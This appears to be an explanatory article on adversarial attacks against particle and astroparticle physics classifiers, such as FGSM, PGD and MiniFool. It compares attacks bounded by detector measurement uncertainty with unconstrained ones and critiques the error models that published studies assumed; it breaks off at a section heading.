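# Adversarial attacks limited by measurement uncertainty: how they are built and how they compare with unconstrained attacks

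## Adversarial examples and classifiers trained on simulated measurements

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph or the record of a particle collision, altered slightly so that a classifier puts it in a different class. The research began with images, where the usual condition is that a person should not notice the change. Particle and astroparticle physicists have since adopted the methods because their classifiers learn from simulated data, and no simulation is exact. An attack gives some idea of how much a small inaccuracy in the simulation could harm a classifier's performance.

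Unlike most image researchers, physicists know the measurement uncertainty of every input. When a detector records a momentum of 80 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, used here as a unit of momentum), experimenters have studied how far off that value could be, so an attack can keep to changes that the detector could not have ruled out. An *uncertainty-bounded attack* limits or penalises the change to each input feature in units of that feature's measurement uncertainty. An *unconstrained attack* limits the change only by a mathematical distance and ignores how the data were measured. Most uncertainty-bounded attacks on physics classifiers date from 2025 and 2026 and come from one collaboration centred on Bonn and Aachen, beginning with *MiniFool*, by Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025). They build on a few standard attacks.

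### Scores, boundaries and gradients

A classifier takes a list of numbers, the features x, and returns a score for each class. The last layer of a neural network usually produces one raw number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1. With only two classes, signal and background, a single score between 0 and 1 is enough. The physicist accepts an event as signal if its score passes a threshold, say 0.5. The inputs that score exactly 0.5 form a surface in the space of features, called the decision boundary, and an attack is an attempt to push an event across it.

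Training relies on a loss J(x, y), a number that grows as the score departs from the true label y. The training procedure computes how the loss depends on the network's parameters and adjusts them to bring it down. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ. It gives, for each feature, the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept only the sign of each entry and moved every feature by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

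x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. An invented event with three features shows how it works. Two describe a jet, which is a spray of particles from a quark or gluon. They are its transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam) and its pseudorapidity (a measure of its angle to the beam). The third is the number of photons in one light sensor. Before training, the physicist rescales each feature by subtracting its average over the dataset and dividing by its spread. Let the averages be 60 GeV, 0 and 7 photons, and the spreads 40 GeV, 1 and 20 photons. A simple classifier multiplies the rescaled features by fixed weights w, adds the results to get z, and returns the score 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

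| Feature | Measured | Rescaled | Weight | Gradient of the loss | Rescaled, after the step | In original units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transverse momentum | 80 GeV | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.51 | 0.4 | 76 GeV |
| Pseudorapidity | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.34 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Photon count | 1 | −0.3 | 1.5 | −0.63 | −0.4 | −1 |

Before the attack, z = 0.60 + 0.16 − 0.45 = 0.31 and the score is 0.58, so the classifier correctly labels the event as signal. A step of ε = 0.1 lowers z by 0.1 × (1.2 + 0.8 + 1.5) = 0.35, to −0.04. The score falls to 0.49, and the classifier now labels the event as background. For a classifier of this form, no other change of at most 0.1 per feature lowers the score more, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out.

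The drop in z is ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, so it grows with the number of features. If the event had 300 features with the same average weight, a step of 0.001 would have lowered z by the same amount. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a classifier of this kind mistook handwritten 3s and 7s for each other 1.6% of the time, and 99% of the time after a signed step of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. That explanation is in some doubt, although the attack works whether or not it is correct. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

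### Stronger attacks, and the access they need

A single step assumes that the gradient stays the same all along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for a projection, which returns the point to the nearest allowed one whenever a step leaves the set of allowed changes. If no feature may move by more than ε, the projection clips each feature to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses lay close together. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from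 small images, but the algorithm doesn't depend on images, and Π can use a different set of allowed changes.

FGSM and PGD fix a budget and do as much harm as they can within it. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. If the classifier's output is a linear function f(x) = w·x + b, with the boundary at f = 0, the shortest way there runs along w:

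r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

In the toy event f is 0.31 and ‖w‖² is 4.33, so r = (−0.086, +0.057, −0.107). For a curved boundary, the algorithm replaces the classifier with its linear approximation, takes this step, and repeats until the label changes. It then increases the total change by 2% to move past the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the algorithm needed changes roughly three to five times smaller than FGSM did on networks for small images, and more than ten times smaller on two networks for large photographs, though they had set the FGSM step large enough to fool the networks on 90% of the images.

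Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the search into a trade-off between two costs. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( largest Zᵢ(x′) for i ≠ t, minus Zₜ(x′); −κ )

where δ is the change, Z are the logits and t is the class that the attacker wants. As long as some other class has a higher logit than t, f is positive and pulls the event towards the boundary. Once t leads by the margin κ, f has reached its floor and only the size of the change still counts. The attacker finds the weight c by trying values until the smallest successful one turns up. With κ = 0 the event stops right at the boundary, where, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, any slight further change may undo the attack. A larger κ pushes it deeper into the wrong class.

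This form of the attack matters for physics because its first term, ‖δ‖, can be replaced with a measure of how far the change strays from the measurement errors. The paper also shows that surviving a weak attack is poor evidence of a classifier's robustness. A defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner broke it every time.

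All these methods need the gradient, and therefore the network's architecture and parameters. This is called *white-box* access. A *grey-box* attacker knows only part of this, perhaps the rough architecture and the training data, and attacks a substitute network in the hope that the altered inputs will also fool the real one. A *black-box* attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers. Attacks are usually weaker when the attacker knows less. For example, the network that Mądry and colleagues hardened in 2017 on the CIFAR-10 image set kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks and over 64% under attacks transferred from other networks. Physicists test classifiers they trained themselves, so they have no reason to give up white-box access. Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) use it for their collider studies in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for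 High Energy Physics*.

### Distances made for the eye

The two most common distances in this literature are L∞, the largest change to any single feature, and L2, the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squares). In the toy example, the signed step has an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 0.173, against 0.107 and 0.149 for the DeepFool step, so the signed step is smaller in L∞ and the DeepFool step is smaller in L2. An L∞ limit of ε lets every feature change by ε at once, whereas under an L2 limit of ε, changing one feature by ε leaves no room to change the others.

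Image researchers chose these distances as rough substitutes for human perception, and Carlini and Wagner say that none of them measures it perfectly. They are at least reasonable for pixels, which all share one scale and are judged by the same viewer. In the toy event, the same ε of 0.1 amounts to 4 GeV of momentum, a shift of 0.1 in pseudorapidity and two photons. It changed one sensor's count from one photon to minus one, which no sensor can record. Flek and colleagues cite such negative signals among their reasons for developing MiniFool.

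The changes to the momentum and the angle are less obviously wrong, but they show a deeper problem with rescaling. It divides each feature by its spread over the dataset, which reflects how much events differ from one another, not how well the detector measured this event. Suppose the detector resolution, the random spread of the readings around the true value, is 5 GeV for the momentum and 0.001 for the pseudorapidity. The change in momentum is then less than one resolution, which is unremarkable, but the change in angle is a hundred resolutions, which the measurement would rule out.

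Clipping the result to a valid range, an option in common attack software, would correct the photon count but leave the angle unchanged. Physicists at first fixed such problems by hand. In *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, Nachman and Shimmin (2019) wanted changes that were small compared with the experimental resolution. They scaled momenta by a relative amount and shifted angles by an absolute one, but used the same round figure for both, 0.001 per step over ten steps. In *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022) left whole-number features and placeholders for missing values unchanged and capped every other change at 25% of the original value. Both are sensible rules of thumb, but neither is based on measured errors.

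Measurement precision was part of the reasoning for limiting adversarial changes from the start. Goodfellow and colleagues justified their limit by arguing that a classifier should not respond to changes finer than the precision of the sensor or of the stored data, which for a typical digital image is one part in 255. Researchers mostly stopped using that argument once the field had settled on invisibility as its criterion.

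### How physicists make and check a classifier

Real collision data has no labels showing whether a given jet began as a bottom quark, so physicists train classifiers on simulated events, where the program that generates the event also records the answer. Stein and colleagues list the stages of the simulation: the initial hard collision, the shower of further quarks and gluons, their conversion into observable particles, and the response of the detector. Errors can enter at any stage. Theorists have to truncate some calculations, and a real detector may be slightly misaligned or miscalibrated in ways that the simulated one is not.

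Experimenters therefore compare simulation with measurement before they trust the classifier. They use a *control region*, a part of the data with little signal, to avoid biasing the final result. According to Flek and colleagues, they mainly compare marginal distributions (the distribution of one feature taken alone, over all events) and occasionally look at several features together. They also check the matrix of linear correlations between pairs of features. To account for the remaining disagreements, physicists rerun the analysis with other event generators, other shower models and shifted detector settings. The spread of the results becomes a *systematic uncertainty*, an uncertainty from imperfectly known calibration, simulation or theory that usually shifts many events together. According to Stein and colleagues, data and simulation typically agree to within 10–20% for the inputs to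 jet classifiers.

Checks on one or two features at a time can miss large differences between simulated and real data. Suppose that three features each take the value +1 or −1, and that their product is always +1 in simulated signal events, always −1 in simulated background, and random for both in real data. Suppose also that, in both simulated and real data, each feature is +1 half of the time and no two features are correlated. The marginal distributions and the correlation matrix then match, but a network that has learned the product separates the simulated classes perfectly and does no better than chance on real data.

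Comparing the classifier's output in the control region would expose a fault this crude. Nachman and Shimmin looked for a subtler one by training a second network to alter jets so that signal jets would score as background, with a penalty for disturbing the mass, momentum or score of background jets. In a mock control region, the altered background still agreed with the unaltered prediction in all three quantities. The χ² values were 14.7 for 14 degrees of freedom (score), 25.0 for 40 (momentum) and 37.8 for 40 (mass), where a value near or below the number of degrees of freedom indicates agreement. This is not very surprising, because a region chosen for having little signal cannot reveal much about a flaw that mostly affects the signal.

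### An attacker who does not exist

The attacker in this literature usually stands in for an unknown flaw in the simulation, since nobody is deliberately trying to fool a neutrino telescope. Nachman and Shimmin picture it as a demon between the collision and its recording that confuses the network as much as it can without showing up in the usual checks. They conclude that if a network withstands the demon, physicists can safely ignore accidental mismodelling of the same kind, which would be milder. They also conclude that if the network fails, the damage is only an upper bound on the effect of a real flaw, and possibly a very loose one.

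The reassuring conclusion holds only if the attack has found the worst case. Nachman and Shimmin call their perturbation mathematically optimal, which is too strong a claim for a deep network. Stein and colleagues concede that a signed gradient step may miss the worst case and can even produce a harmless perturbation.

The word "adversarial" has a second, easily confused use in physics. Englert, Galler and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Uncertainties with Adversarial Neural Networks*, trained a classifier for Higgs boson events together with a second network, the adversary, which was trained to predict from the classifier's score alone which setting of a theoretical parameter the simulation had used. The combined loss rewarded the classifier when the adversary failed, until the score no longer depended on the setting. This method makes a classifier insensitive to an uncertainty that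 physicists have already identified and can simulate. An adversarial attack instead alters events to flip their class, searching for sensitivities that no one has identified.

### Measuring the damage

The *signal efficiency* is the fraction of true signal events that the classifier accepts, and the *background rejection* is the fraction of background events that it rejects. Lowering the classifier's threshold raises the efficiency but reduces the rejection, so the efficiency means little without the rejection. In Flek and colleagues' example, which separates pairs of top quarks from pairs of W bosons, the network accepts 60.0% of the signal at a background rejection of 87.6%, compared with 39.4% for a few simple cuts on the jets.

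The ROC curve plots signal efficiency against background acceptance for every threshold. The area under it, the *AUC*, summarizes the classifier's performance in one number, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network for top quarks has an AUC of 0.842. In the MiniFool paper, Flek and colleagues instead report the area above their curve, a convention of the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, but a higher value still means a better classifier.

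Nachman and Shimmin measure how useful a classifier is for a search by dividing its signal efficiency by the square root of its background acceptance. This ratio is the factor by which the classifier improves the statistical significance of a discovery. Their best network reached a factor of about 2.5, and a simpler one about 1.5. A signed gradient attack on only the signal events reduced each factor by about 30%.

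The *fooling ratio* is the fraction of events whose predicted class changes under the attack. It can change quite differently from the efficiency because it counts changes in both directions, while in the efficiency they offset each other. Suppose a classifier accepts 600 of 1,000 signal events in the nominal sample, the simulated events before any attack. If the attack makes it reject 30 events it had accepted and accept 10 it had rejected, the fooling ratio is 4%, but the signal efficiency falls only from 60% to 58%.

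## Turning measurement errors into limits on a perturbation

The attacks described so far allow every rescaled feature the same change ε. An uncertainty-bounded attack starts instead from an error model, a rule that gives each feature of each event a standard deviation σᵢ. (If the errors are Gaussian, 68% of readings fall within one standard deviation of the true value and 99.7% within three.) In their collider studies, Flek and colleagues chose a very simple rule, in which the error is a fixed fraction fᵢ of the measured value:

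σᵢ = fᵢ · |xᵢ|

The *pull* on a feature is its change Δᵢ divided by its measurement uncertainty σᵢ. It has no unit, so shifts in momentum and angle can be compared. The attacker still has to decide which combinations of pulls to allow.

### From error bars to allowed events

The easiest choice is a box, in which no feature may change by more than N standard deviations:

|Δᵢ| ≤ N · σᵢ

In an invented event with two jets of 60 and 40 GeV, an assumed resolution of 2% gives standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.8 GeV. With N = 3, the attack may shift the first jet by up to 3.6 GeV either way, to between 56.4 and 63.6 GeV, and the second by up to 2.4 GeV. If the first jet has a pseudorapidity of 0.5 with an error of 0.1%, that feature must stay between 0.4985 and 0.5015. Projected gradient descent then clips each feature to its own interval instead of using a common ε for all features.

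A box checks each feature separately, so moving both jets by three standard deviations is as acceptable as moving one. A limit on the sum of the squared pulls makes the features share a single budget:

Σᵢ (Δᵢ / σᵢ)² ≤ R²

The allowed events now fill an ellipsoid, which is longest in the directions that the detector measures worst. With R = 3, the 60 GeV jet can still move by 3.6 GeV, but only if nothing else changes. If both jets move by the same number of standard deviations, each can move by 2.1, which is 2.5 GeV for the first and 1.7 GeV for the second. MiniFool, by Flek and colleagues, uses the average of the squared pulls instead of the sum, and treats it as a penalty that grows with the size of the changes rather than as a hard limit.

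Squared pulls have no sign. Raising both jets by two standard deviations costs 2² + 2² = 8, and so does raising one and lowering the other. That is reasonable if the two errors are unrelated. But if one fault in the detector affects both jets, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the covariance matrix Σ describes this. Its diagonal holds the squares σᵢ², and its other entries record how strongly each pair of errors goes together. The cost becomes

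Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

With a correlation of 0.8 between the two errors, the penalty is now 4.4 for raising both jets by two standard deviations and 40 for raising one and lowering the other by the same amount. Flek and colleagues mention this version as an easy extension of MiniFool but did not use it in any of their three applications.

### What the published attacks assumed

These constraints are only as accurate as the values of σ used to set them. The table lists the values from the two papers by Flek and colleagues. IceCube is a neutrino telescope with 5,160 light sensors in the Antarctic ice, and its classifier takes each event's record as a set of images. A track is the reconstructed path of a charged particle, and its impact parameters are the distances by which it misses the collision point, across the beam (d₀) and along it (z₀). Missing transverse energy is the momentum imbalance caused by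 undetected particles such as neutrinos.

| Classifier's task | Inputs | Assumed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tau or electron neutrino (IceCube) | Amplitude per sensor and 3.3-nanosecond time bin | 10% of the recorded amplitude; empty pixels stay empty |
| Top-quark pair or W pair | 12 quantities describing the jets and a lepton | 2% on transverse momentum, 0.1% on angles, 0.5% on impact parameters |
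| Quark jet or gluon jet | Up to 50 tracks per jet | The same |
| Missing transverse energy above or below 60 GeV | All tracks in the event | 4% on p_x, 0.1% on p_y, 4% on p_z, 0.2% on d₀ |
| Bottom-quark jet or other jet (CMS) | More than 600 quantities | One arbitrary scale for all of them |

The last row hardly counts as an error model. Flek and colleagues found the real uncertainties of so many inputs difficult to quantify, so they set them all to 1 after normalisation and varied one common factor. They call the result a simple stress test and warn that the factor has no physical interpretation. The attack is therefore effectively unconstrained, although it uses the algorithm of a constrained attack.

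Flek and colleagues claim some realism for the other four rows. They say that the values for the track inputs of the quark–gluon task reflect realistic detector resolutions, and that 10% is roughly right for IceCube. Both claims can be checked, at least in part.

### Where a percentage goes wrong

For track momentum, 2% is a good guess. *Search for long-lived particles decaying to leptons with large impact parameter* (2021) reports that the CMS tracker's average momentum resolution in 2017 and 2018 was 1.5% for tracks between 1 and 10 GeV.

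For jets it is far too small. *Jet energy scale and resolution in the CMS experiment in pp collisions* (2016) gives typical resolutions of 15–20% at 30 GeV, about 10% at 100 GeV and 5% at 1 TeV. A 60 GeV jet should therefore have a standard deviation of at least 6 GeV, not 1.2, and a box of three standard deviations should extend at least 18 GeV in each direction. *Jet energy scale and resolution measured in proton–proton collisions* (2020) reports similar resolutions for ATLAS, the other large general-purpose detector at the Large Hadron Collider, from 24% at 20 GeV to 6% at 300 GeV.

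These percentages fall with momentum because a jet's error has several causes, and only one of them grows in proportion to the momentum. The ATLAS Collaboration fits the resolution with

σ / p_T = N / p_T ⊕ S / √p_T ⊕ C

where ⊕ means adding the squares and taking the root, and N is now a noise term, not the width of the box. Electronic noise and overlapping collisions contribute about the same number of GeV to every jet. Fluctuations in the deposited energy grow with the square root of the momentum. The constant C covers effects such as energy lost in inactive material, and ATLAS expects it to dominate only above roughly 400 GeV. A fixed percentage keeps C and drops the rest, so it fits worst for the soft jets that make up much of an ordinary sample.

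The rule also breaks down for quantities that can be close to zero. The clearest case is the azimuth φ, the angle around the beam. At ATLAS, φ is measured from an x-axis that points to the centre of the accelerator ring. Under a 0.1% error, the φ of a jet flying in that direction cannot change, while a jet on the opposite side, at φ ≈ 3.1, has a standard deviation of 0.003. A different choice of axis would change which events the attack allows, even though the detector would be the same. In the quark–gluon task, the angles are distances from the jet's axis, so the limits are tightest for the tracks nearest the core. Flek and colleagues saw no visible change in the pseudorapidity difference of the leading track, which they attributed to the small allowed error.

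The assumed 0.5% error is even less accurate for impact parameters. Many tracks come straight from the collision point, so their measured d₀ is mostly error. In the CMS data from 2017 and 2018, the d₀ resolution improved from 75 to 20 micrometres as momentum rose from 1 to 10 GeV. For a track with a d₀ of 50 micrometres, 0.5% is 0.25 micrometres, which is 80 to 300 times too small. An error of 0.5% would equal a resolution of 20 micrometres only at a d₀ of 4 millimetres.

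The limit on a change to d₀ shouldn't scale with the size of d₀ anyway. *Description and performance of track and primary-vertex reconstruction with the CMS tracker* (2014) attributes the error to the position resolution of the innermost pixel hit for fast particles, and increasingly to scattering in the detector material for slow ones. The two impact parameters also differ in precision. *Commissioning and Performance of the CMS Pixel Tracker with Cosmic Ray Muons* (2009) found errors of about 18 micrometres across the beam and 35 along it for cosmic-ray muons above 20 GeV.

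Flek and colleagues noticed the problem at zero. In a second version of their attack, modelled on Carlini and Wagner's, they replace |xᵢ| with 1 whenever it is smaller than 1. This lets the frozen features change, but by an amount that depends on the unit. An impact parameter near zero gets a standard deviation of 5 micrometres if it is stored in millimetres, but 0.005 micrometres if it is stored in micrometres. A minimum based on each feature's measured resolution would avoid this.

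In IceCube, a limit set as a percentage of each pixel's value leaves the dark pixels unchanged. Flek and colleagues attacked only the pixels with a recorded signal, which has the advantage that the attack cannot add light where a sensor recorded none. But a pixel with an expected count of half a photon stays empty 61% of the time, so an empty pixel is weak evidence that no light was expected there. Counts in lit pixels are also uncertain, because a count with an expected value of n typically fluctuates by √n, which is 10% for a hundred photons and 100% for a single one. The image for one real tau-neutrino candidate contains about 6,000 photons spread over 30,000 pixels, so small counts matter. An error of 10% may well describe how accurately a sensor converts light into a signal, but it leaves out the random variation in the number of photons.

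### A detector with a preferred axis

The missing-energy task assumes an error of 4% on p_x and 0.1% on p_y, the two components of momentum across the beam. Flek and colleagues explain the small error on p_y by saying that the measured transverse momentum tightly constrains p_y and ties it to p_x, and that they wanted to avoid artificially distorting the momentum balance. But the same argument applies to p_x. A collider detector surrounds its beam on all sides and is not built to measure one of these directions forty times better than the other. With these values, a 10 GeV track has an error of 0.4 GeV if it points along the x-axis and 0.01 GeV if it points along the y-axis.

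Freezing p_y doesn't protect the balance either. For a 10 GeV track at 45 degrees, both components equal 7.07 GeV. Shifting p_x up by one standard deviation adds 0.28 GeV and, since p_y barely changes, turns the track by about 0.02 radians. The tracker measures direction and transverse momentum as separate parameters. If its angular error is 0.001 radians (close to what the other two collider tasks assume at this angle), a shift of one standard deviation in p_x turns the track by about 20 standard deviations in angle.

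The link between the components that Flek and colleagues describe is a correlation, and the covariance matrix is the right tool for it. With a momentum error of σ_T and an angular error of σ_φ, the entries are

Σ_xx = σ_T² cos²φ + p_T² σ_φ² sin²φ

Σ_yy = σ_T² sin²φ + p_T² σ_φ² cos²φ

Σ_xy = (σ_T² − p_T² σ_φ²) sin φ cos φ

For this track, with a momentum error of 1.5%, p_x and p_y each have an error of 0.11 GeV, and their correlation is 0.99. The attack may therefore change the magnitude of the transverse momentum, but hardly its direction. Perturbing p_T and φ, whose errors are nearly independent, and then computing p_x and p_y is equivalent and simpler.

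### Values that no event can have

Even a perfect table of errors would leave some impossible events inside the allowed set, because some quantities take only discrete values. An electric charge is +1 or −1, and a jet contains a whole number of particles. The inputs to the CMS jet classifier include such counts, as well as yes-or-no flags that mark, for instance, an identified photon. An attack that changes a flag from 1 to 0.98 produces an input that the experiment could never record. Flek and colleagues keep the charge fixed in their collider studies, which avoids impossible charges but also rules out real mistakes, such as a track reconstructed with the wrong charge.

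Negative light signals are another example. With a fixed percentage error, the box cannot carry a feature across zero as long as N times f is below 1. If the error model has a constant floor, small signals can become negative, so the attacker also has to clip the result to the physical range.

Conservation laws tie several features together. Momentum perpendicular to the beam must add up to zero, and physicists use this to infer what escaped detection. In CMS, the missing transverse momentum is minus the vector sum of the transverse momenta of all reconstructed particles. If an attack raises the 60 GeV jet by 3.6 GeV, a missing momentum of 50 GeV pointing directly away from the jet must become 53.6 GeV. If the two features have separate error bars, an attack can change one without the other, making the record inconsistent.

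The same happens with any input computed from other inputs. The top-quark classifier receives the momenta of the two leading jets and the number of jets above 40 GeV. The assumed errors may lower a second jet from 40.5 GeV to 38.1 GeV, and the count should then fall by one. The paper lists no uncertainty for the count.

Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, use a public dataset for finding Higgs bosons, in which the problem is much larger. Of its 30 inputs, 17 are labelled as primitive quantities and 13 as derived from them, including several masses and the ratio of two of the momenta. Their distribution-preserving attack, CONSERVAttack, chooses a change for each feature separately and limits only the effect on the histograms and correlations of the whole dataset. If it raises a lepton's momentum from 40 to 41 GeV next to a tau particle of 50 GeV, nothing requires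 the ratio to change from 0.80 to 0.82. Bechtle and colleagues say that the method needs continuous or nearly continuous features and count all 30 inputs as continuous, although one is the number of jets.

A covariance matrix can express an exact relation only in the limit. The matrix for two momenta and their sum has no inverse, because breaking the sum should cost an infinite amount. In practice it is easier to attack the measured quantities u alone and let fixed formulas h produce the full input, x = h(u). The chain rule supplies the gradient:

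∇ᵤJ = (∂h/∂u)ᵀ ∇ₓJ

The error bars then apply to u, where the detector's resolution is known, and every derived feature stays consistent by construction. Thresholds and counts still need separate treatment because they change in discrete steps and have no useful gradient.

### Random errors and common shifts

So far σ has stood for detector resolution, which affects each event independently. A calibration error, such as an energy scale that is 1% too high, shifts all events together. The two can differ greatly in size. *Performance of CMS muon reconstruction in pp collision events* (2012) reports that in CMS's 2010 data the overall muon momentum scale had an uncertainty of 0.2%, while the measured momentum of a single muon below 100 GeV had a random error of 1% to 6%.

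Whether the random or the common error matters more depends on the number of events. For a single 60 GeV jet, a resolution of 10% gives a random error of 6 GeV, and a scale uncertainty of 2% gives a common error of 1.2 GeV. In the average over 10,000 such jets, the random error falls to 6/√10,000 = 0.06 GeV, but the common error is still 1.2 GeV. The common error is the larger one once the average includes at least 26 jets.

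An attack that gives every event its own box ignores this distinction. It could raise each of the 10,000 jets by one standard deviation without any single change looking unusual, but the average would rise by 6 GeV, which is a hundred times its random error and five times the scale uncertainty. Flek and colleagues similarly criticise MiniFool for permitting one-sided shifts across a whole sample. They argue that realistic experimental and modelling uncertainties should look like Gaussian fluctuations around zero. This is right for resolution but wrong for calibration, because a calibration error does produce a shared one-sided shift.

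So the two kinds of error need different sets of allowed changes. For resolution, each event e gets its own change, within the limits set by its own errors. For calibration, the attacker chooses a few numbers θₖ once, and they apply to all events:

xₑ′ = xₑ + Σₖ θₖ · sₖ(xₑ), with |θₖ| ≤ N

Here sₖ(xₑ) is the shift that a one-standard-deviation error in source k would cause in event e. The ATLAS Collaboration lists 125 such sources for the jet energy scale, with a total uncertainty between 1% and 5% for jets near the centre of the detector. In deriving the calibration, it treats each measured source as fully correlated across all jets and independent of the other sources. The sources affect jets of different momentum differently, and some depend on whether a quark or a gluon started the jet, so the same error can shift signal and background by different amounts. ATLAS warns against merging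 all the sources into one, because that would make the total errors of all jets fully correlated.

With independent errors, an attack on the 100,000 events of the top-quark dataset can vary up to 1.2 million numbers, one for each of the 12 features in each event. With common shifts, it can vary at most 125, however large the dataset is, and it cannot push one event up and a nearly identical one down just because they lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary.

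Simulated events need one more correction. A simulated jet has already passed through a simulated detector, so its momentum already contains one random error, and moving it by another full resolution counts that error twice. What remains uncertain is whether the simulated resolution has the right size. ATLAS accounts for this by adding a little random smearing, with a width given by

σ_smear² = (σ_nom + |σ_NP|)² − σ_nom²

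where σ_nom is the nominal resolution and σ_NP its uncertainty. At 300 GeV, with a resolution of 6 ± 0.5%, the extra smearing is 2.5%. At 20 GeV, with 24 ± 1.5%, it is 8.6%. By this standard, the 2% that Flek and colleagues assumed for jets is about right at high momentum and too small for soft jets, though they present their limits as based on detector resolution. For a recorded event, such as one of IceCube's tau-neutrino candidates, the full resolution is the better choice, because there the physicist wants to know whether the same particle could have left a slightly different record.

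## Why a change inside every error bar can still be improbable

Error bars limit how far each feature may move, but not how the movements combine. Detector noise pushes some features up and others down, so its effects on the classifier's score largely cancel. An attack chooses the sign of each change so that every effect moves the score in the same direction. The difference between the attack's total effect and that of noise grows with the number of features.

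### Noise and the worst corner of the box

Take a classifier with a linear score and D features, each measured in units of its own uncertainty. The change to feature i is then its pull pᵢ, and the weight wᵢ is the change in score per standard deviation:

Δz = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ

If the errors are independent and Gaussian, each term has a standard deviation of |wᵢ|. The variances add, so noise moves the score by a standard deviation of

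s = √(Σᵢ wᵢ²) = ‖w‖₂

which is the L2 norm of the weights. An attacker confined to a box of N standard deviations does the most harm by moving every feature to its limit, in whichever direction hurts. That point is a corner of the box, and it moves the score by

N · Σᵢ |wᵢ| = N · ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the sizes of the weights. If all D weights have the same size a, the L1 norm is Da and the L2 norm is √D · a. The worst case is therefore N√D times the standard deviation of the noise.

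| Features | Box (N) | Worst case, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance that noise does as much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 12 | 3 | 10.4 | about 10⁻²⁵ |
| 600 | 1 | 24.5 | about 10⁻¹³² |

These feature counts are realistic, since the top-quark classifier has 12 inputs and the CMS jet classifier has more than 600. However, no real network weights all its inputs equally.

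The worst corner is farthest away, in standard deviations of the noise, when all the weights are equal. If one feature has a weight of 1 and eleven others have 0.1, the worst corner at N = 1 is only 2.0 standard deviations away. If a single feature decides everything, the distance falls to N standard deviations. The square of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ can be read as an effective number of features, which is about 4 in the twelve-feature example.

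With very few features, an attack confined to a narrow box can even be weaker than noise. The toy event from the first section had z = 0.31 and assumed errors of 5 GeV on the momentum and 0.001 on the pseudorapidity. With an error of one photon on the photon count, the weights per standard deviation are 0.15, −0.0008 and 0.075. The worst corner of the box at N = 1 lowers z by 0.23, which is not enough to flip the event. Gaussian noise with the same errors shifts z with a standard deviation of 0.17 and flips the event in about 3% of draws, because it can move a feature by more than one standard deviation.

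Likewise, with noise in 12 features, at least one pull is larger than 1 in 99% of draws, and the largest is typically about 1.9. The worst corner at N = 1 has no pull larger than 1, so a physicist who checked the changes one feature at a time would find the attacked event less suspicious than an ordinary noisy one.

### Why a chi-squared test passes

The usual way to judge all the pulls together is to add their squares. Under independent Gaussian noise, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with D degrees of freedom, which has a mean of D and a standard deviation of √(2D). At the corner of a box with N = 1, every pull is +1 or −1, so the sum is exactly D. With 12 features, noise gives a sum of 12 or more in 45% of draws, so the change easily passes this test. However, noise would shift the score this far in the harmful direction only once in 3,800 draws.

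The corner at N = 3 fails the same test, even though every feature is within three standard deviations. Its sum is 9 × 12 = 108, where noise would give 12 ± 4.9, and the p-value is about 10⁻¹⁷. At a 5% significance level, the test rejects corners beyond N = 1.32 for 12 features and beyond N = 1.05 for 600. As features are added, a chi-squared limit thus permits smaller pulls, but the harm it permits grows with √D.

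The sum of squares depends only on the length of the vector of pulls, not its direction. A box in 12 dimensions has 4,096 corners, all with the same sum, but only one is the worst for a given event. The contributions to the score largely cancel at most of the others. For the same reason, the combined p-value of 1 that Flek and colleagues report for an event attacked with MiniFool shows only that the changes are small.

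A test of direction would use the weights:

T = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ / ‖w‖₂

Under noise, T has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the worst corner at N = 1 gives ±3.5 for 12 equal weights. T is a fair test because its weights were settled when the classifier was trained, before anyone drew the noise, and it measures the only thing that matters for the decision. The corner therefore stands out from typical noise, even though any exact list of 12 errors is improbable.

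Noise alone could shift a single event this far. In a dataset of 100,000 events, it would shift about 27 this far in the harmful direction, while the attack can shift all of them.

These probabilities assume independent errors. Suppose instead that a single fault shifts all 12 features together, each by one standard deviation, and that the signs match the weights. The worst corner is then a one-standard-deviation fluctuation of that fault, and something at least as harmful happens 16% of the time. The corner is improbable as detector noise, but its probability as a calibration error depends on which common shifts the detector can produce. If the correlations are known, √(wᵀCw) replaces ‖w‖₂ in T as the standard deviation of the noise in the score, where C is the correlation matrix of the errors.

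### Image classifiers that withstand noise

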